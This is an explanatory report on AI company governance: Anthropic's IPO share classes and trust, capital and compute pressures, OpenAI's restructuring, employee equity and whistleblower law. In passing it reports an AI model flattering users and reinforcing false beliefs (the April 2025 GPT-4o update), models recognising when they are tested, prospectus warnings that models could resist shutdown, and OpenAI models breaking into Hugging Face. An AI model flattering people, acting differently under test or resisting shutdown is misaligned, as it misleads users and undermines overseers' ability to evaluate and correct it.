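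Class F was the biggest change. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before and that the change was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The Class F share keeps its voting weight however many new shares Anthropic sells.

Dario Amodei can't decide alone how to cast the Class F votes. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus. If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders.

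Founder control can survive several departures, because it starts to wind down only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic takes back the share without payment after another 450 days. After that, Class A holders would decide general matters, and the trust would keep its seats as long as Class T still existed. Directors would also start serving staggered three-year terms, a traditional defense against hostile takeovers, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report.

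### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that they can. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, made a similar point in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He said that in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a model a couple of months for extra tests, founders and employees might ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights".

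According to NPR, dissolving Anthropic's trust takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. The trustees' consent isn't among these requirements, so Mowshowitz and Tallarita are right that the trust doesn't have the last word. But any one founder could block the dissolution by withholding approval.

The amount of outside support the founders need depends on whether their Class F votes count toward the shareholder majority. If they count, seven founders who agree have 50.1% and need nobody else. Mowshowitz and Tallarita both describe an alliance with employees, which suggests that the votes don't count, or at least aren't enough.

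Without Class F, the founders and employees might not have enough votes to dissolve the trust using Class A shares alone, even though business partners' Class N shares carry no votes. The founders' shares, as listed by Financial Express, were worth about $141 billion at the offer price, and NPR put the equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion. Together, these stakes are at most about a third of the company. Their chances would be better if dissolving the trust is one of the "limited matters" on which the employees' Class E stock carries votes. Public shareholders could also supply the missing votes, and those who wanted faster releases would be willing to.

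Before the listing, holders of 85% of the votes could have changed the trust even if some founders objected. If NPR's description covers every route, investors now need the agreement of all seven founders. Founders who agree among themselves once needed 75% of the votes of most preferred investors, but now need only a simple majority of shareholders. This lower threshold is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 statement that the supermajority would grow. Unanimity is generally hard to achieve, but less so for seven people who left OpenAI together and own almost identical stakes of 241 million to 245 million shares each.

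### Who would win a dispute over speed?

Public shareholders can't force faster releases if both the founders and the trustees want to wait. They can't outvote the founders or the trust, as The Tech Portal points out. They can sue over the board's duty to balance interests, but Delaware's safe harbor would protect an informed and disinterested decision to delay. They could gain influence only if the founders split. If one founder left and the other six divided three against three, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, and the public could influence who fills three of the seven seats.

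Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and makes its employees poorer. Tallarita expects the price to react when a safety decision hurts profits, and expects investors to then press the company. Those investors would be pressing people whose financial interests are much like their own.

Suppose the founders want to release a model next week and the trustees object. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees can't order a halt. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss the chief executive either. They have to persuade the four directors they elected, who owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, or replace them with people more inclined to wait. The four directors could then order the delay and dismiss Amodei if he refused.

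The trustees would need time to learn of the problem, agree among themselves and perhaps find new directors, and by then customers might already be using the model. The founders would probably win a quick dispute unless the trust's directors already shared the trustees' doubts.

If the trustees want a long slowdown, such as a year of fewer and later releases, and the founders object, the trustees have better odds at first. They would have time to assemble a board that agreed with them, and that board could appoint a chief executive who accepted the slower schedule. But the founders would also have time, and if all seven acted together, they could ask shareholders to dissolve the trust. The founders would then win, because a year of disappointing sales would give most shareholders a reason to agree.

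Delaware law could help the trustees, because it normally requires directors to approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it. If dissolving the trust requires such a change, directors loyal to the trust could refuse to propose it, unless the failsafe provides a way to bypass them.

The founders could also threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them, which worked at OpenAI in November 2023. Anthropic's trustees would be in a worse position than OpenAI's board was, because employees may be able to vote against them as well as quit. But many of those employees joined because they cared about safety. If the test results were frightening enough, some of them might side with the trustees, and the founders might disagree among themselves.

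### What the trust has done so far

No dispute of this kind between the trustees and the founders has become public, so these predictions are based on the rules and on what happened at OpenAI. The trust at first elected one director and now elects a majority. Some of its original trustees have left, but Shah still chairs it.

Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, has also taken a role in Anthropic's governance. He said in Anthropic's announcement that AI's effects will depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". As a former central banker, he has experience resisting demands for quick results, but he is less likely to spot a flaw in a safety test. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which fits its stated purpose and its first trustees.

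The best public example of restraint at Anthropic is Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use, and kept Mythos for selected partners. Stavros Gadinis, who directs a center for law and business at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay Mythos. He added that they felt they were "leading the pack" at the time.

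Anthropic's delay in releasing a valuable model is some evidence that its structure lets it hold such models back. The delay is only weak evidence of the trust's influence, because the founders wanted it too. A better test would be a case where the trustees wanted to wait, the founders didn't, and a rival was about to overtake the company.

### Is it safer to trust the founders than the shareholders?

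Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The case for giving them more votes is that shareholders see the cost of a delay immediately but may never see the accident it prevented. The founders' block of votes also makes a hostile takeover very unlikely to succeed, which removes one cause of the "amoral drift" that Hart and Zingales describe.

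The founders have also given some reasons to trust them. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. In early 2026, Anthropic resisted letting the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. A chief executive who cared only about short-term sales would probably have given in.

But the founders still face financial pressure. Each holds shares worth more than $20 billion, and giving away 80% would still leave each with about $4 billion. The charitable share doesn't remove the incentive to raise the share price, because a higher price means more to give away, as it does at the OpenAI Foundation.

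Class F also doesn't require the founders to use their votes for safety. UA.News reports that their voting power doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own, so they could sell most of their holdings or change their minds about AI risk and still decide general votes.

A bigger weakness of the insulation argument is that Class F wasn't needed to keep shareholders from taking over the board, because the trust's four seats already did that. The founders' votes add control over the other three seats, most mergers and shareholders' proposals. Together with the unanimity rule, they also keep investors from abolishing the trust, but Anthropic could have done this without strengthening the founders, by requiring the trustees' consent to abolish it.

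Such a rule would have its own danger, because five people who choose their own successors might become careless or wrong, and nobody could remove them. Anthropic is right to want a way to end the trust in an emergency. But it could require the approval of a large majority of shareholders who are neither founders nor employees, so that the people the trust oversees couldn't abolish it with support mainly from their own staff.

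The trust's control has even weakened a usual check on the founders. Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

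Anthropic's overseers have fewer financial conflicts than OpenAI's, but less power to intervene. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from a release, while the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake rises or falls with OpenAI's sales. But OpenAI's safety committee can stop a model directly, and two state attorneys general can enforce the terms of the Foundation's control. OpenAI's managers and investors also can't abolish that control without the consent of the Foundation's board, although most of its members help run the business. A safety researcher with a worrying result therefore has a more direct way to get a binding order at OpenAI, though Anthropic's trustees have less reason to ignore her.

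### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's trust is unusual, since most large technology companies have no such body. Its share classes resemble those that keep founders in control at other companies, as *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an ordinary Delaware charter (*Certificate of Incorporation*, 2022). Shareholders elect the board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes together through shares that carry ten votes each. The directors can hold back a Gemini model if they believe releasing it would damage the company, but no outside group can replace them if they don't.

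Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the votes at Meta. For years the company resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, The Straits Times reports. These shareholders wanted more caution, and founder control made them easy to ignore. Anthropic's founders could defeat a similar proposal with their Class F votes, but its supporters could still take their case to the trustees, who would be free to elect directors who agreed with them.

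xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX, whose stock market listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Elon Musk. No independent safety body is known to choose SpaceX's directors, so the care xAI takes depends largely on one man, along with whatever regulators and customers demand. A reckless chief executive at Anthropic could lose his job to four directors he didn't choose, and to get rid of the trust behind them he would need the other six founders and a shareholder vote.

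## How does the need for capital affect safety decisions?

Most investors in OpenAI and Anthropic can't order or forbid a release, but they can still influence safety decisions. They can decide how much to pay for shares and attach conditions to their money, and both companies know they will need to raise more.

### From a high valuation to an expensive delay

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO* gives the same valuation. For an investor who paid that price to earn 15% a year for five years, OpenAI would have to be worth about $1.7 trillion in 2031. If the market then valued it at 25 times its annual profit, it would need a profit of about $69 billion. If a quarter of its revenue were profit, it would need revenue of about $275 billion, more than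 five times its annualized revenue in November 2026. Other assumptions give different figures, but revenue would have to grow under any reasonable ones.

Anthropic had similar expectations to meet. In August 2026 it was projecting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to the Reuters timeline in CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion equals $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to nearly triple to meet that projection.

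That growth depends heavily on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers can also leave easily. Many large ones have no long-term contract, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO: $42 billion loss, $2 trillion valuation?* A company in this position can lose sales quickly if its next model is late.

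Amodei called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. According to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, Reuters described the model as a response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, and that current models were not the problem. This explanation is consistent with caring about safety, but it also meant that the slowdown required no commercial sacrifice that month.

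Better models and more customers require computing power, and Anthropic has to order it long before it knows how much it will need. The company links its recent efficiency to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and its own use of Claude.

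Suppliers want long commitments in return. The largest ones in Anthropic's confidential September prospectus, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported them from Reuters, were:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
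| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |

Anthropic's September prospectus put its total spending commitments at $518 billion or more, about 80% of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. In October, journalists added up the contracts in the public filing and estimated around $800 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that these totals use different methods and include some spending that may never happen. Anthropic's own figure on 10 November was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as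 Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That figure also includes contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions. The investment site AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) put these at about $213.8 billion of the slightly lower total from a week earlier.

### What a fixed cost does to a two-month delay

Anthropic owes its suppliers $70.7 billion a year, or nearly $12 billion every two months. It owes this money whether or not it releases the model, so a two-month delay costs it only the sales it loses.

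A fixed contract does take away one way of limiting that loss. In the earlier example, a two-month delay cost a company $4 billion. Suppose this is all lost revenue, and that with fewer sales the company needs $1.5 billion less computing. The delay costs $2.5 billion if the company can hand that computing back, but the full $4 billion if it has to pay for it anyway.

Computing contracts add little to the cost of delaying a launch while computing is scarce. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, and it runs its computing as one shared pool. If it postponed a launch, it could therefore use the idle capacity to serve other customers or run extra safety tests. The contracts would make delay much more expensive if demand fell short and the company had to pay for unused machines.

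Fixed costs also matter to a company that might run out of money, but the headlines about Anthropic's losses are misleading about that risk. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. Some investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record a loss as the shares rose in value, although no cash left the company. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* puts the operating loss, which is the loss from running the business, at $693 million for the first half of the year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third because of $5 billion in short-term computing.

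Anthropic had also raised $141 billion from investors by the end of June and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It raised roughly another $105 billion before fees by selling shares in November. If a two-month delay had reduced sales by a fifth from their third-quarter pace, Anthropic would have lost a little over $2 billion, about 1% of its June holdings and November proceeds combined.

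Anthropic's finances look tighter in later years. Of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments, $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year through 2030, well above Anthropic's current revenue. Anthropic can afford to hold back a model in 2027, but a year of slow growth in 2029 could leave it short of money unless it has raised more from investors.

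### Lenders and suppliers that want growth

Lenders usually discourage risky expansion, because they lose money if the borrower fails and gain little if it does extremely well. Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Broadcom and Google, have weakened this restraint by agreeing to absorb part of the losses on some of the debt behind Anthropic's computing if the company stops paying. Both suppliers profit when more of Google's AI chips go into use. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains that their agreement makes the debt cheaper and attracts lenders who would otherwise want more evidence about such a young company.

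Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to lend it up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments tied to milestones for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon has no board seat, and its shares in Anthropic carry no votes. But the cloud channels of Amazon, Google and Microsoft together brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that companies with several roles in its business may have incentives that are "not fully aligned" with its own.

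A long contract commits Anthropic to paying for growth. The xAI contract is easier to leave, which would help if Anthropic wanted to slow down. But xAI, which makes a competing model, can also end it with 90 days' notice, and this leaves Anthropic more exposed to xAI's decisions. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

None of these terms is known to require Anthropic to release a model by a certain date.

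### Money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. Their stakes would become ordinary shares only if OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed on 31 March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. It was the largest private investment any technology company had raised at that point. SoftBank would provide $10 billion first and the rest by the end of the year. It said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not changed its legal structure by 31 December 2025.

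These terms gave OpenAI a reason to restructure quickly, but they don't show that investors insisted on ending the charity's control. OpenAI dropped that part of its plan in May 2025. Two months before SoftBank's deadline, it completed a restructuring that kept the charity in charge. Investors got ordinary shares without caps, which was probably what they cared about most.

The deadline may have helped the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if they went to court and the case dragged on, whereas the states lost nothing by waiting. This is an inference, and no published document shows that the states used the deadline as leverage. But such leverage would help explain why a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars accepted 20 concessions.

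The conditions affected safety only indirectly, because they rewarded OpenAI for changing its legal structure and did not mention any model or test. To see how growth pressure affects a product, we need a case where the company's measurements favored a release but some staff had doubts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, praised bad ideas, and could encourage anger, impulsive decisions and false beliefs. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

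On 2 May, OpenAI published an unusually frank review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which better answers get higher scores and the model learns to produce more of them. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the added score had probably weakened the influence of the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check.

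OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before launch. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare results from users given the new version with results from users given the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release thought the updated model's behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it.

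OpenAI chose to launch the model because its test results were good, even though testers felt uneasy about it. According to the review, this was the wrong decision, and the testers had noticed something important. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking future launches, even when it could not measure them precisely and the other results were good.

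The episode closely matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about measurable tasks. The company gave more weight to users' approval, which it had measured, than to the testers' doubts, which had no number attached. A company with no investors could have made the same mistake for the same reason. The review doesn't mention revenue, competitors or pressure from shareholders.

The New York Times reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that users in the tests were more likely to come back each day to the flattering version of the model, and that a team responsible for the model's behavior had thought something seemed off about it. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 about severe competitive pressure, and that one of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

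A target for daily users gives staff a reason to prefer a model that people return to, whether or not it is good for them. But the reported target came six months after the update, so it can't have caused the update. The update went out less than four weeks after the SoftBank deal, but nobody has produced evidence of a connection. The documents show that OpenAI let measures of users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts. OpenAI plausibly did this because it needed growth to justify its valuation, but that is an inference.

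OpenAI gave up little by reversing quickly, because it still had the old version, customers were complaining, and no rival gained much from the withdrawal. It would be much harder to withdraw a flagship model that customers loved over a danger they couldn't see.

### Was postponing OpenAI's listing a sacrifice?

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but on 11 September Altman ruled out a listing that year. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He said the company needed to work out what safety and alignment would require and how the industry and governments could cooperate.

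There is a sensible argument that a company is better off without new shareholders who expect fast growth if it may soon have to pause training or withdraw a product. Sam Altman promised not to race toward a public listing until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*.

The timing weakens the safety explanation for OpenAI's listing date, though. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, notes that the date had already been 2027 for months. When that date first surfaced in June, the reported reason was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Before that, the finance chief had told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. Safety was at least the third explanation for much the same date. Stan adds that the safety explanation could still be true, and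 that safety may have become the main reason after the attack on Hugging Face in July. But we can't point to anything OpenAI did differently because of it.

OpenAI had little need to list its shares in September. It had raised $122 billion six months earlier, and Altman said the company felt no pressure to list. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told Marketplace that OpenAI had been raising money from technology firms, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds. Many of these investors would otherwise have bought the shares after a listing.

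Postponing the share sale did not slow OpenAI's business either. On 10 September, the day before Altman's interview, the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks that ran on the new GPT-6 Astra. Delaying a share sale does not change which products customers get or when, so it is weak evidence that a company would delay a model.

By December, delaying its listing had become more expensive for OpenAI. It was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors on worse terms than it had hoped for in September, while Anthropic had just raised about five times that amount in a month. If private investors become reluctant and OpenAI still postpones its listing and cites safety, that explanation will be more credible than it was in September.

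### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public while the same worries were in the news. It priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and sold 956 million of them, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares, so about $79 billion of the $81.3 billion total went to the company before fees and about $1.9 billion to the founders. Business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The stock closed its first day, 19 November, at $97.17.

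Amodei argued that the sale would make caution easier because it put Anthropic in a stronger financial position and so strengthened its resolve "to do the right thing". The figures support this argument in the short run, because a company with more than $200 billion doesn't need to rush a model out to pay next month's bills.

Anthropic raised money to grow, and its investors will expect it to. Based on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz thinks the core of its business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic says it will lose to rivals without this. CBS News reports that Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more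 autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

The company warned investors that caution might cost them money. Its prospectus says that precautions could let less careful rivals improve their models faster, Yeni Şafak reports. It also describes safety work as resource-intensive, with an uncertain return, according to Dagens PS. Its first page sets out the directors' duty to balance interests. These disclosures will make it hard for investors who later complain about a delayed model to claim they weren't warned.

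### Does a listing make a company safer or more hurried?

A listed company must disclose things that a private one can keep to itself. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models may recognize when the company is testing them, which severely limits its ability to judge how safe they are. It also said that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If so, a developer could cause more harm than it and its insurers could pay for.

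Disclosure also makes hiding a known problem more expensive. If a company tells investors that its safeguards work, conceals test results showing that they don't, and then has an accident, shareholders can sue over the misleading statement. Employees who write and approve statements to investors know this, and some will insist on checking them.

Securities disclosure leaves a large gap in protection. A prospectus describes dangers in general terms, and a long list of them helps the company defend itself later. Readers can't learn from a warning that models could "resist shutdown" whether next month's model did so in testing. Securities law also protects people who buy shares, who may not mind a risk that falls mostly on others.

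Quarterly reporting creates pressure to release models quickly. If most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, a two-month delay could reduce the revenue in its next report, which analysts would compare with their forecasts. A private company could explain the same delay in confidence to a few dozen large investors. When OpenAI missed its internal revenue target in 2026, it had no public share price that could fall.

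A fall in the share price would hurt a company like Anthropic mainly by making it harder to raise money and by reducing the value of employees' shares, because the founders' votes and the trust keep shareholders from replacing the board. The effect should be small while the company has plenty of cash and grow as larger computing bills come due. Listing therefore probably gives outsiders better information about the risks, but makes a delay harder to defend when the company most needs new money.

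## Do employees act as a check on their company?

Researchers can put pressure on an AI company by withholding their work, much as investors can by withholding money. Few people know how to train or test the largest models, and rivals want to hire them, so these employees have unusual bargaining power. OpenAI's staff used it in November 2023 to bring back Sam Altman as chief executive. But much of the pay at AI companies comes in shares that employees earn over several years and often can't sell without the company's help. This gives them a reason to stay, keep quiet and hope the company grows.

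### Shares that employees can't easily sell

When a company hires someone, it usually promises them shares and hands these over gradually, a process called vesting. An employee who leaves keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.

For years, OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled the holder to a share of future profits. There were no profits to share, so a unit was worth whatever an investor would pay for it in a tender offer. OpenAI decided when to hold tender offers and who could take part. Current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of units in October 2025, shortly before the recapitalization replaced the units with ordinary shares.

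Anthropic's staff also had to wait for the company to arrange a sale. In 2025 it offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. When the company listed in November 2026, it was worth about 24 times as much, so an employee who had sold the full $2 million gave up shares that might have fetched almost $49 million, or somewhat less after dilution by new shares.

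Since the listing, employees have been able to sell shares on the market, but with limits on when and how many. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number, price and date of each sale in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum.

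Teresa Greenip, who advises Anthropic employees on their finances, said these plans could let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more freely. Employees who know more about the business are better placed to object to what it does. But they can't sell their shares quickly before objecting, and insider trading law would often forbid it anyway. An employee who publicizes a bad test result will probably still own most of her shares when the news affects the price.

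### What a researcher gives up by leaving

Suppose a researcher joins a company with a grant of shares worth $4 million. The shares vest evenly over four years, but she gets nothing if she leaves in the first six months. The share price then triples, so the grant is worth $12 million. The table uses the higher price throughout.

| She leaves after | She keeps | She gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Nothing | $12 million |
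| 6 months | $1.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 18 months | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 3 years | $9 million | $3 million |

The cost also depends on where she goes. If a rival offers her a new $4 million grant after 18 months, she will earn $2.5 million of it over the remaining term of her old grant. Joining the rival would then cost her $5 million, while leaving the industry for a university job with no shares would cost her the full $7.5 million. If the share price had never risen, the rival's offer would have made up for everything she lost.

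After three years she would lose little by resigning, but she still has a reason not to damage the company. If she has sold none of her vested shares and her public warning cuts the share price by 5%, she loses $450,000.

Money can also make an employee more independent. Someone who has already sold several million dollars' worth of shares doesn't need her next paycheck, so she can risk annoying her employer. Around 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million after the listing, and nearly 600 held more than $100 million, according to estimates from the share-tracking firm Hill.com in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. As they sell, more of them will be able to resign without much hardship.

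IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, who discussed the figures with CNN, said Anthropic had had very little attrition so far and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. Low turnover would also be expected if employees liked their work and trusted the company's leaders.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee normally owns vested shares outright. At OpenAI, until May 2024, she could still lose her vested units after she left.

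OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused to sign risked losing units they had already earned. OpenAI could also shut them out of tender offers, which would leave them little chance of selling their units.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. By refusing, he stood to lose about $2 million in equity, which he said was most of his family's wealth.

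The journalist Kelsey Piper disclosed the terms in Vox that May. Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat to vested equity, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Piper then published company documents containing the terms, including some that Altman had signed. His signature doesn't prove he had read the clause, but it made his ignorance harder to excuse. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise of silence. It also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

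The threat worked if people signed, so it is a weak defense that OpenAI never carried it out. The threat also makes the public record before May 2024 less reliable, because a former employee who said nothing critical about OpenAI may have had no complaints or may have kept quiet to avoid losing a few million dollars.

OpenAI probably gave in quickly because the terms were hard to defend and it lost little by dropping them. Every current employee would eventually leave, so even those who didn't care about AI risk had a personal interest in the change.

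### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of AI's dangers come from things that no law yet forbids.

They asked companies to accept four principles, which the website AI for Less Suffering summarizes:

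- No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
- A process for raising concerns within the company with verifiable anonymity.
- A culture that lets staff criticize risks to regulators and the public.
- No retaliation against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most controversial. A company can reasonably fear that an employee will misjudge a risk and publish trade secrets, or details of a weakness that criminals could use. The signers answered that employees should go public only as a last resort. But someone has to decide when the other processes have failed, and the employee and the company will often disagree about that.

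OpenAI replied that it agreed on the importance of rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. It did not accept the fourth principle. In October 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These steps brought both companies closer to the first two principles, but they don't show how a manager would treat an employee who raised a concern.

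### Whom does the law protect?

California went further with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models. The law requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers, but only if they work for a developer of such models and their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

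The company may not punish these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the new law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

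Under SB 53, employees can take a report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not protect them for going to a journalist or posting on social media. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

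The duty to inform directors could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023. If employees had trusted a regular channel enough to use it, the board would have had more information than Sutskever's memo provided.

SB 53 would help less in the dispute over a two-month delay. The safety researcher can't explain her results, so she may not have reasonable cause to believe they point to a specific danger on that scale. An engineer on the product team who saw the same results might not be covered at all. The catastrophic risk rule also wouldn't protect anyone who reported a model that merely flattered its users, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

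In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill covered employees and contractors in any state and let them report dangers to public safety even if the company had broken no law. It would close some of the gaps in California's law, but it too was designed for reports to the authorities and within the company.

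### "Pacing the Frontier"

Few people signed the 2024 letter, and most of them were at odds with their employer. On 28 July 2026, a much larger group published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and their employers supported it.

The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,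 and Meta*). The statement came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

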